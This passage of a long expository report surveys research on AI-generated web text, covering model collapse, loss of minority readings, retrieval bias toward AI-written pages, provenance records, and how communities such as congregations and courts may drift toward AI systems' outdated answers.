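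*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a third, much higher estimate of about 24 per cent of pages in all languages in August 2026, and 33 per cent of English-only pages. The English figure is more than three times Pew's, although both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58 per cent of the total. Even if none of the excluded pages contained AI text, 33 per cent of the rest would still be 19 per cent of all English pages.

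Much of the remaining difference probably comes from correcting for the detector's errors. In its simplest form the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Pew's figure of 10 per cent is likely to be too low. If a detector catches half of all AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written ones, then flagging 10 per cent of pages implies a true share of 18 per cent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, in which the detector's error rates vary with language and other features of the page.

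The types of website rank in the same order in both studies. The first column of figures shows the percentage of English pages that Pew's detector flagged in early 2026, and the second shows the corrected estimate by Visokay and colleagues for all languages in August 2026.

| Domain | Flagged pages | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| .org | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| .edu | 1.0 | 6.1 |
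| .gov | 0.8 | 5.8 |

Visokay and colleagues also ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. AI-written text appeared on about 12 per cent of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and on about 28 per cent in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. If religious and legal websites follow this pattern, people still write most official announcements of a change, but the accounts on parish and association sites of how members received it are more likely to be AI-written.

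Dolezal and colleagues tested whether AI-written pages are also more alike in meaning. They computed embeddings of the texts and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of pages. The average for AI-written or AI-assisted pages was 0.0701, 33 per cent higher than the 0.0526 for the others. Both averages are close to zero because randomly paired pages usually have little in common. The difference could mean that AI-written pages express a narrower range of views, or just that they cover a narrower range of subjects. Finding out whether AI text narrows debate within a tradition would require comparing human and AI pages on the same disputed question.

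The study described in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* found no significant loss of variety in writing style and no significant increase in factual errors. The finding on factual errors is weak evidence because the study's fact-checkers covered only about 250 sites.

### How a minority reading disappears

Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity in models that learn, generation after generation, from the output of earlier models. A minority reading shows how it works. Suppose that 1 per cent of the texts about a passage of scripture give that reading, and that the next model learns from 100 of them, picked at random. The probability that none of the 100 contains it is

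(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each model sees only the output of the one before, the reading cannot return.

The risk of losing a reading depends on how many copies of it the sample should contain. If the reading has a share p in a sample of n texts, the probability of missing it is about e^(−np). A reading with a 1 per cent share should appear about 100 times in 10,000 texts, so the chance of missing it is practically zero. But a reading that should appear only once has a 37 per cent chance of being missed, however large the sample is. A well-known minority position is therefore safe for many generations, but the custom of a few villages may be lost within one.

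Readings that survive the first round can still disappear later, because each reading's share changes a little from one model to the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) summarises a result for models that learn only from AI text. Eventually only one outcome remains, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its initial share. The minority reading would therefore have a 99 per cent chance of vanishing and a 1 per cent chance of becoming the only one. A community split evenly between two readings would also end up with only one, determined by chance.

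With large samples, this takes a very long time. The usual measure of diversity for two readings, p(1 − p), is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. At that average rate, it halves in 69 generations when n is 100 and in about 690,000 when n is a million.

A second effect is faster and does not come from sampling error, so more data would not prevent it. Software often sharpens a model's probabilities before it picks words, by raising each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.8, a reading with a probability of 1 per cent appears in only about 0.3 per cent of the output. If the next model learns that share perfectly and generates text in the same way, the reading falls to about 0.08 per cent.

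Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention in 2024 with studies in which rare content disappeared first. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined what disappears and in what order, using a method borrowed from experiments on iterated learning. In those experiments, each person in a chain learns an artificial language from the person before, and the learners gradually make it more regular.

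Guo and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 passages from the Pile and had it write 50,000 new ones, which became the only training text for the next generation. They ran this for ten generations, first with Llama 2 and then with Mistral, and repeated each version of the experiment five times. Every generation started from the same original model, so only the text passed from one to the next.

By the tenth generation of Llama 2, the rarest quarter of English sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Irregular verb forms fell by 43 per cent. Models were writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more frequent "went" largely survived all ten. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while purely grammatical ones lasted 8.7.

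The experiment measured grammar, so it supports the claim about minority readings only by analogy. Guo and colleagues also replaced all the text in every generation, which is the worst case.

### When the human text stays

Developers have no reason to discard human text each time they train a new model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model's drift stays within a limit if developers add AI text to the original human text instead of replacing it, and confirmed this on several types of model.

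A simplified case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates a single quantity, such as the share of a minority reading, from n texts, and that random sampling adds an error with variance v. Under replacement, each new error adds to all the earlier ones, so after k generations the variance is kv. Now suppose that the collection keeps everything and grows by n texts each time. The newest batch is then only 1/k of the collection, its error counts for only 1/k as much, and the variance is

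v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/k²) < 1.65v.

After ten generations, that comes to 10v if each generation's text replaces the earlier texts and 1.55v if it is added to them. Adding also keeps the human texts with the minority reading in the collection, so a later model can still learn that reading from them.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the catastrophic results come largely from unrealistic replacement, as Jarvis and colleagues report. They also argued that researchers use the term "model collapse" for several different things. They thought humanity might train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse, but they accepted that loss of diversity is a real problem and often harms smaller groups most.

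Accumulation keeps errors from growing without limit, but it does not remove every bias. If human texts give a minority reading 1 per cent of the time, AI texts give it 0.3 per cent, and the collection contains equal amounts of both, the reading's overall share falls to about 0.7 per cent.

Dohmatob and colleagues raised a separate concern that AI text may stop models from improving as their training collections grow. *Context Collapse* reports that this can happen when AI text makes up 0.1 per cent of the collection, while Jarvis and colleagues put the figure at about 1 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues also give a worked example, based on the theory, of cutting a model's error to a tenth. With human text alone, this takes 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. If a tenth of the examples are AI-written, it takes 100,000.

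This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's result, because error can stay within a limit over many generations and still stop falling as data grows. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may be too pessimistic. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that researchers are still working out when such effects appear in large-scale training.

Most of this theory is about a model that learns from its own output, but models on the web also learn from each other's. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Human text enters the network as a source that never changes. They prove that errors stay under control if every model gets information from a reliable source, either directly or through other models.

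A model with no connection to a stable source can also harm models that learn from it. In one example, a model that learns only from its own output collapses, and so does a second model that learns partly from the first, even though the second also has a stable source. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical methods, so they only suggest what might happen with large language models.

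### Why a recent change has less protection

Wu and colleagues assume that all models are trained toward one fixed target. Under that assumption, an archive of human text from before 2022 is an excellent source because it will never change. But in a living tradition, the target changes when the tradition revises a reading, and the archive still records the previous one.

The 2018 revision of the Catechism had four years of human-written commentary before ChatGPT appeared. All commentary on a 2026 ruling comes after ChatGPT, so models must learn the ruling from the years with the most AI-written text. This suggests that accumulation protects old readings better than new ones, though none of the studies above compares the two.

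The table extends the earlier arithmetic to show how large the effect might be. As before, there are 10,000 documents with the old reading, and people write 500 documents a year with the new one. AI-written documents are now added each year, on the assumption that models state the new reading at the same rate as it occurred in all the text up to the end of the previous year. The table gives the new reading's share after five years.

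| AI-written share of new documents | New reading's share | With new documents weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 71% |
| 35% | 19% | 62% |
| 50% | 18% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% |

When AI text makes up about a third of new documents, close to the Pew and Dolezal figures, it sets the new reading back only slightly, and the old human text is still the larger obstacle. Giving new documents more weight still helps, but less than it would without AI text, because the AI-written documents get the extra weight too. When AI text makes up 90 per cent of new documents, the extra weight hardly helps.

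The result is worse if models always give whichever reading is more common in their data. Every AI-written document would then repeat the old reading until the new one appeared in more than half of the data. If models wrote more than half of the new documents on the subject, the new reading would never reach that share.

The web measurements partly support the inference. AI text is much more common on recent pages than on the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues found that its share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. But AI text is least common on government and university sites, where many new rules first appear.

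The inference also depends on which reading the AI-written pages contain. A model that looks up the current rule before writing a page adds a copy of the new reading. Models can produce such pages faster than people can, so AI text could help a new reading spread. The danger of repeating the old reading is greatest for changes that models don't look up, such as a gradual change of custom with no official page. To settle this, researchers would have to collect AI-written pages about a change with a known date and count how many give the old reading and how many give the new one.

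### Filtering and checking AI-written text

Developers could try to remove AI-written text before training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, describe a program that screens whole collections, using three measurements: variety of vocabulary, frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models differ in the probability they give a text. They combine these in a list f and compute its distance from older human text,

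s = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ),

where μ is the average for the older text and Σ describes how the measurements vary together. A collection with a high s is suspect.

Repetitive human text can also score high, so Myakala and colleagues tested the program on legal, clinical and programming texts. Their first threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, though a better method of setting it came close to the target. In a small training test, they found no loss of accuracy from AI text, but they saw a risk of harm when the filter removed more text than was AI-written. Liturgies and collections of legal formulas are repetitive too, so a developer would need to test a filter on them before relying on it.

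Comparing new text with old text carries a further risk for living traditions, because human writing changes as well. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that a detector trained on texts from 2010 became gradually worse at recognising human writing from later years up to 2020, although language models wrote very little of what people read in that decade. A filter like this could discard the first human documents that use a community's new vocabulary.

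Simple word filters have already caused a similar problem. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used training collection whose makers discarded every document containing any of about 400 "bad words". This removed a lot of abuse, but it also removed text in which members of a group used a former insult for themselves, which kept the older, hostile meaning in place. The same could happen to a religious minority that adopts its opponents' name for it.

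A developer can have a person or another model check AI text and keep what passes, instead of removing all of it. Guo and colleagues compared three versions of their ten-generation experiment, which kept every passage, a random 70 per cent, or the 70 per cent that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether a summary of it kept its meaning.

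They then measured how systematically sentence structure followed meaning. The score started at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. The quality filter also reduced the loss of irregular verbs from 43 to 15 per cent. But the filter did not test whether a passage was up to date, so a clear and consistent page that presents the 1997 paragraph on the death penalty as current teaching would pass easily.

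Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, explain where such checking leads in the long run. In their mathematical model, a verifier with its own belief θc accepts an example (x, y) when

|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc,

which means that y is close enough to what the verifier would expect. The number r sets how tolerant the verifier is, and σc allows for noise. Checking prevents collapse and can improve the model at first. Over many rounds, however, the model's estimate moves to θc, whether or not θc is correct. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens.

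The early improvement also appeared in a practical test with handwritten digits. A model trained on only 500 real images produced clearer digits after 40 rounds of retraining with checks, while a model retrained without checks got much worse.

The choice of verifier is therefore decisive for a tradition. If the verifier is a model that learned the old reading, it may reject correct statements of the new one and pull later models back to the old. A scholar from the community can prevent this, but the retrained model will then move towards that scholar's side of any open dispute. Yi and colleagues also mention earlier theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting the text that people most prefer eventually eliminates diversity.

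Training only on pages saved before November 2022 is the surest way to avoid AI-written text, but it also excludes every change that communities have made since then.

### Small communities and their Wikipedias

Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will reach small and poor communities first. These communities' texts are already rare in training collections, and rare text disappears first. AI text may also make up a larger share of what exists in their languages, because generating text is cheap while collecting and checking human text is expensive. A community that wants models to keep its language may have to publish AI-written text in that language, which would add to the problem.

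There is little direct evidence of how AI-written text affects retraining. Jarvis and colleagues measured how predictable sentences in several languages were to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then added sentences that the model had generated. They report that predictability shifted most in languages with less text. But the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of text online, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

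They also consider whether collapse could be useful. In human iterated learning, repeated transmission makes a language easier to learn, and a chain of models might lose errors more easily than truths because there are many different ways to be wrong. This is less reassuring for a tradition, where a reading that few people hold is not necessarily an error.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17 per cent of web pages without English contain AI-written text, about half the share for English-only pages. This is little evidence against the claim that AI text affects small languages more. The group without English includes German, Spanish and Chinese, so its average is almost no guide to the share in a language with a few thousand pages.

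Wikipedia gives a better view of those languages, because its articles are often a large part of what is available online. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reported that volunteers working in four African languages estimated 40 to 60 per cent of the articles in their editions to be uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had passages produced this way.

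These are estimates by volunteers and journalists, and not all machine translation comes from large language models. The effect on training is much the same, though. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) points out that developers use such sites to improve their models' command of small languages, and so train them on the mistakes of earlier translation software.

A model can also produce a form of language that no community uses. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, describes a workshop with speakers of Seediq, an Indigenous language of Taiwan whose four dialect communities share one language label. The organisers asked Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese into Seediq. In this single demonstration, the speakers mostly understood the result, but it mixed features of different dialects.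 The organisers could not tell whether the prompt or the retrieval system was at fault. If editors published such text, the next model would learn the mixture as ordinary Seediq.

Machine translation can work well when people check it. Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) reports on the Open Knowledge Association, which pays translators to review AI drafts of Wikipedia articles. In an evaluation of 119 articles, the translators changed 27 per cent of the AI-written text before publication, and about three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced. Between 5 and 6 per cent of the errors altered the meaning. The association's founder wrote the post, but the figures do not favour the software. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours an article.

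Few small communities have that much time. According to Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), the Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles in May 2026, but only three administrators and 84 editors who had been active in the past month. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to its Wikipedia in twenty years, according to a committee member's decision in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Eurac Research's *Greenland* recounts that non-speakers had filled much of the site with faulty machine translations. The committee accepted a proposal to close it, partly because the nonsense could misrepresent the language. The closure prevents new machine-made articles on the site, but copies that crawlers made earlier remain available for training.

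## AI-written text in search results

Retrieval can return a newly published page that contains no new interpretation. For example, a website owner might ask a language model for an article on Catholic teaching about the death penalty. The model combines several older pages into a fluent summary, which the owner posts under today's date. If the older pages quoted the 1997 paragraph, the summary may quote it too, and its date can help it rank because rerankers give later dates a slight advantage. Once enough such articles exist, a reader who finds the same reading on six sites may conclude that the whole community holds it.

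### An experiment with restated pages

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured how far AI-written pages can fill search results. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with reference answers, and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote twenty more pages per query, each based on a random combination of the original ten.

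The researchers added these synthetic pages one at a time and had two programs choose the ten best pages from the growing pool. One was BM25, a keyword ranker that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The other was GPT-5-nano, which also answered the question from the chosen pages. The table gives percentages, with BM25's result first and GPT-5-nano's second.

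| Synthetic pages per query | Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of the top ten | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 68 / 68 |
| 5 | 33 | 43 / 45 | 69 / 70 |
| 10 | 50 | 68 / 76 | 69 / 71 |
| 20 | 67 | 81 / 80 | 68 / 70 |

At the start, when there were only five synthetic pages, more than four on average ranked in the top ten. By the end, only about two of the ten original pages were still in the top ten, whereas a random ranking would have left more than three. Of the pages the model cited in its answers, 82 to 87 per cent were synthetic.

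These pages had advantages that most AI-written text lacks. GPT-5-nano was instructed to write as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to include distinctive keywords from the original pages, which helps to explain why even the keyword ranker favoured them. Some of their success was deserved, since a larger model judged 67 per cent of them correct, compared with 52 per cent of the originals. This is probably because a page that combines several sources is more likely to include the answer. GPT-5-nano also both wrote and ranked the pages, so it may have ranked text in its own style higher. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that models' answers collapse when the models retrieve their own articles, but has yet to test what happens when one model reads another's.

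### Why accuracy stayed the same

Checking only the accuracy of the answers would not have revealed the change. The test compares each answer with a reference answer, so an answer based on ten separate accounts gets the same mark as one based on ten versions of a single account. The difference matters when the account is wrong. If two independent pages each have a 20 per cent chance of containing a certain mistake, both will contain it 4 per cent of the time, but if the second page restates the first, both will contain it 20 per cent of the time.

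*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test for this, which instructs a model to trace each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for a claim. Two pages that paraphrase the same source share a root and count as one. By this standard, Yu and colleagues' thirty pages per query never had more than the ten roots they started with. The summaries may preserve much of what the original pages said, but a reader can no longer tell how many people said it, or when.

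Another common check, trusting an answer when several models agree on it, has the same weakness. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from different companies read passages that all contained planted falsehoods. Their agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99 per cent of the time. Checking facts doesn't reveal a missing side either. In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), reviewers found that all 252 documents created for an experiment were clearly one-sided, although their sources supported every verifiable claim. A search about women deacons could return ten accurate pages that all argue for the same answer.

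Outright falsehoods are easier to keep out. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added pages in which a model had replaced correct facts with plausible errors. These pages made up as much as 24 per cent of the top ten results with the keyword ranker, but GPT-5-nano excluded almost all of them. It might be less successful with a superseded religious teaching, because that would agree with much of its training text.

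### What live search engines cite

In a study of four AI search engines, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect. It flagged about 16 per cent as AI-written. The share was about 28 per cent for Copilot, 15 for Gemini, 9 for Perplexity and 7 for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector missed 31 per cent of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

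This doesn't show that the engines prefer AI-written pages, since such pages may be just as common on the web as a whole. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*. They studied AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, for queries on subjects such as health and money. The summaries cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages had the same search rank. The difference came mainly from citations to pages outside the retrieved results.

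*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which covered 55,393 popular queries, found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. But reputable organisations also publish AI-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos found pages flagged as AI-written even on government sites.

### The dispute over source bias

Yu and colleagues' synthetic pages had better keywords and often better content than the originals. It is a separate question whether retrieval systems prefer AI-written text when a human page says the same thing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, called this preference source bias. They had the model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts from a collection called SciFact and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages from another, NQ320K. They then mixed the rewritten texts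 with the originals and compared how highly each retriever ranked the relevant ones. Their measure is

relative difference = (H − A) / (½(H + A)) × 100,

where H is the retriever's score for human versions and A its score for AI versions. For the top result alone, these are essentially the percentages of queries for which a relevant human or AI version comes first. A positive result favours human text, and the scale runs from −200 to 200.

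Keyword rankers tended to rank human-written texts above AI versions of them, while all four neural retrievers, which compare embeddings, tended to do the opposite. Contriever, one of the neural retrievers, put a relevant human abstract first for 24 per cent of SciFact queries and a relevant AI version first for 31 per cent. A difference in content is unlikely to be the cause, because people who compared 50 pairs from each collection almost always judged the two versions equally relevant. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed that retrievers overrate predictable, low-perplexity text, which language models usually write.

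Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that all four neural retrievers had received supervised training on MS MARCO, which uses labels to mark which passages answer which queries. They tested Contriever and three other retrievers before any such training and found no uniform preference for human or AI text. On SciFact, Contriever initially favoured human text, with a relative difference of +19.9. After the standard training on MS MARCO, it favoured AI text, with a difference of −25.5. When they instead trained it on the human passages of NQ320K and tested it on that collection, the difference was +96.4, but training on AI rewrites of the same passages gave −49.7.

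Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently pushes retrievers towards AI text, but their figures are less consistent. In their tests of four retrievers on two collections, the trained retriever favoured AI text in seven of the eight cases, but training had moved it towards human text in three of the eight. Most of the retrievers they trained themselves also became much worse at finding relevant passages, so the clearest case is Contriever, for which they used a published version. Their evidence against the perplexity explanation is stronger. If that explanation were right, a retriever should usually give the higher score to the version it can predict better. This happened only about half the time, and only 42 per cent for Contriever on SciFact.

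In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied Chinese judgments) examined whether training on relevance labels leads retrievers to favour AI text. They subtracted the AI share of the top five results from the human share, giving more weight to higher positions. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured AI text on all 14 collections tested, while the preferences of eight other models varied. The effect was usually modest. A typical score of −0.1 means that AI text took 55 per cent of the weighted positions and human text 45.

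Huang, Bi and colleagues call relevance labels a plausible contributor to retrievers' preference for AI text, but not the sole cause. The passages people label as relevant tend to be more fluent, and to use slightly more specific words, than the rest of the collection. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will therefore favour AI text, although nobody trained it to do so. However, fluency and word choice correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, so other features of the text must also be involved.

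They also tested two corrections. The first averages the differences between the embeddings of AI and human versions of the same passages to find a direction n, of length 1, in which AI text typically differs. It then removes that component from each passage's embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n.

The first correction requires no retraining and left between 10 and 67 per cent of the original bias, depending on the retriever. The second correction makes the irrelevant passages used in training as polished as the relevant ones. It reduced the average bias from −0.097 to −0.023, but the retriever became worse at finding relevant passages.

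Keyword rankers do not reliably favour human text either. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that these rankers favour whichever text shares more of the query's wording. With queries written by people, the keyword ranker BM25 favoured human text on all eight collections. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, this preference weakened on every collection and reversed on some. This matters for AI search because, according to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), the engines rewrite each question into new queries and cite mostly from the top of their own rankings.

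All the rewriting experiments compared versions of the same content. In that case, source bias would replace a priest's explanation with a paraphrase of it, which does the reader little harm. None of the experiments tested the case that is riskier for a living tradition, in which a human-written page announces a revision and an AI-written page restates the old rule. The two pages may have almost equal similarity scores, so a slight preference for polished prose could decide which one the model receives.

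### How far better ranking and provenance can help

Removing source bias would not solve the problem of restated pages. Given ten originals and twenty equally relevant restatements, an unbiased ranker would still fill two-thirds of the top ten with restatements on average. To prevent this, the system has to identify which pages derive from others and count each original source once.

Yu and colleagues suggest ranking pages by provenance, the record of where a text came from, as well as by relevance and factual accuracy. They also propose filters that flag fluent pages with few attributions before they enter the search index. Such a filter could easily exclude a sermon, since preachers rarely cite their sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead ranks documents partly by how reliable their type of source is. Its test collection had only 120 documents,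 all about health, where most people would trust a clinical study over an anonymous post. Members of a religious community may disagree on whether a bishop's letter outranks a theologian's book.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that a detector cannot establish a document's history from its style, because people can write like a model and can also revise a model's text until it looks human. Publishers could instead attach a signed record of a page's origin when they create it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) points out that such tools verify which device or program produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a person wrote the text or that it is true. A signed page from the Vatican would prove that the wording of paragraph 2267 of the Catechism is the Vatican's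 own, but a signed copy of the outdated 1997 wording would pass the same check.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a standard better suited to retrieval, in which each page would carry a declaration of its origin, the pages it derives from and how much human oversight it received. A retrieval system could then group ten summaries of one ruling and show the ruling itself. Getting publishers to make honest declarations would be difficult. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that producers who benefit from hidden provenance have no reason to reveal it. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages their detector had flagged and found no disclosure of AI use on any.

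Provenance records can be useful even if only some publishers adopt them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that they can raise confidence in authenticated material even though they cannot label everything else, and recommends starting with official announcements and other content whose authenticity matters most. A church, court or council of scholars could sign its rulings, and a search system could then rank them above unsigned summaries, however many there are. A curated corpus achieves much the same by excluding the summaries, provided that its curator checks where new documents come from.

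These measures all require the community to have published something. If a mosque's scholars explain a change only after Friday prayers, there is no ruling to sign and no original to rank above the summaries. Grouping pages by original source might show that forty articles on the mosque's practice all derive from one visitor's 2015 account. The system could then tell the user that it has a single old source, which is more honest than citing forty recent ones. Somebody would still have to ask the scholars what they now teach and publish the answer.

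## When the community itself learns from the model

An AI system's account of a tradition can match the community's current view for two reasons. The developers may have updated the system, or the members may have moved towards its answers. Suppose a chatbot still describes a dress rule that a congregation has dropped. New members ask it how to dress, and enough of them follow the answer that the rule comes back. Anyone who then checks the chatbot against the congregation's practice will find it accurate.

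### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of influence mathematically. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant may default on a loan charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy for changing data is to retrain, but each retrained model changes the data for the next one. If the data changes little enough in response to small changes in the model, and the measure of error meets certain conditions, this process settles at a stable point, where retraining returns the same model.

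One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In simplified form, the probability of heads is

0.5 + μ + εθ,

where μ is the coin's own bias, θ is the bias the model predicts, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. With no model, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A model that predicts 70 per cent raises the rate to 74, and a retrained model that predicts 74 raises it to 74.8. The series settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, or 75 per cent, where the predictions are exactly right.

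The model with the smallest average squared error is not the stable one. It predicts a bias of μ/(1 − 2ε), or 83 per cent heads, when the true rate would be about 77. That prediction is wrong, but it makes the coin easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the mistake adds. Both models raise the rate above the 70 per cent the coin would have had without them. A community has no obvious reason to want to become easier to predict, and a model's low error is weak evidence that it has left the community's tradition alone.

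### A toy model of a slowing tradition

A toy model with invented numbers shows how this could mislead someone testing whether an AI system is current. The community has a position on a line, which might represent how strictly it applies a rule. Without the AI system, the community would move a distance d each period. The system copies the position the community held L periods ago, and members give the system a weight a, between 0 and 1.

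If the community moves at a steady speed v, the system is always Lv behind it. Each period's movement is then a weighted average of the community's own step, d, and a step back to the system's position, −Lv:

v = (1 − a)d − aLv, and therefore v = (1 − a)d / (1 + aL).

With a = 0.5 and L = 1, the community moves at a third of its natural speed, and the gap between system and community falls from d to d/3. A freshness test would show a large improvement, although the system copies with the same delay as before. For any a and L, the gap and the speed shrink by the same proportion, because the gap is always L times the speed.

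The table gives the community's speed as a percentage of d.

| Weight given to the system | Delay of one period | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% |

Faster retraining helps up to a point. Even a perfectly current system halves the speed of change when a is 0.5, because half of the weight goes to the community's current position.

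The result depends on the strong assumptions that the community would move steadily in one direction without the system, that all members give the system the same weight, and that they treat its answer as guidance on what to do rather than as slightly old news about what others do. It also assumes that the system copies accurately and adds no ideas of its own. A system that helped members find new arguments would raise d, though in the example with a = 0.5 and L = 1 it would have to triple d to restore the original speed. Slower change is not always a loss, since a community may welcome a check on careless drift. To tell whether the tradition is slowing or the system is well informed, researchers would have to measure the speed of change as well as the gap, perhaps by comparing congregations that use AI with similar ones that do not.

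### Who already consults the models

Nobody has measured the weight a for any tradition, but surveys show that many people who interpret traditions for others use AI. In the December 2025 survey of 442 US Protestant pastors behind Barna's *New Research*, 24 per cent said they wrote or edited sermons with AI, and 36 per cent said they used it to research biblical or theological topics. Only 13 per cent did not use it at all. Barna says sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since early 2024, but the earlier figure of 12 per cent counted pastors who said they were comfortable with the practice, whether or not they did it.

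In the survey, 71 per cent of the pastors felt cautious about AI, and 63 per cent worried that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. Their use of AI may therefore have little effect on what they teach. If 24 per cent of pastors gave AI a weight of 0.2 in their sermons and the rest gave it none, the average weight would be about 0.05. In the toy model with a delay of one period, that would slow change by about 9 per cent.

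US federal judges use AI too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges in late 2025. More than 60 per cent of the 112 who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 22.4 per cent used it daily or weekly, and that legal research was the most common purpose. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the judges who didn't reply had used it, the share of the full sample would be about 13 per cent. Lawyers have adopted AI faster than courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

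US courts often give a term its ordinary meaning, the sense in which most speakers would understand it, and a few judges have asked models what that meaning is. In 2024 the appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted models about "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a case in which the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that the results of such experiments are brittle and often arbitrary, and that nobody has shown that a model's predictions match the judgement of the relevant community of speakers. If speakers began to talk like the models, the match would improve without any improvement in the models.

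There is some evidence that speakers are picking up words from AI models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reviews a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. The study attributed the rise to ChatGPT using a synthetic control, which estimates from comparison data what would have happened without it. However, many academic speakers read from scripts, some of which a chatbot may have written.

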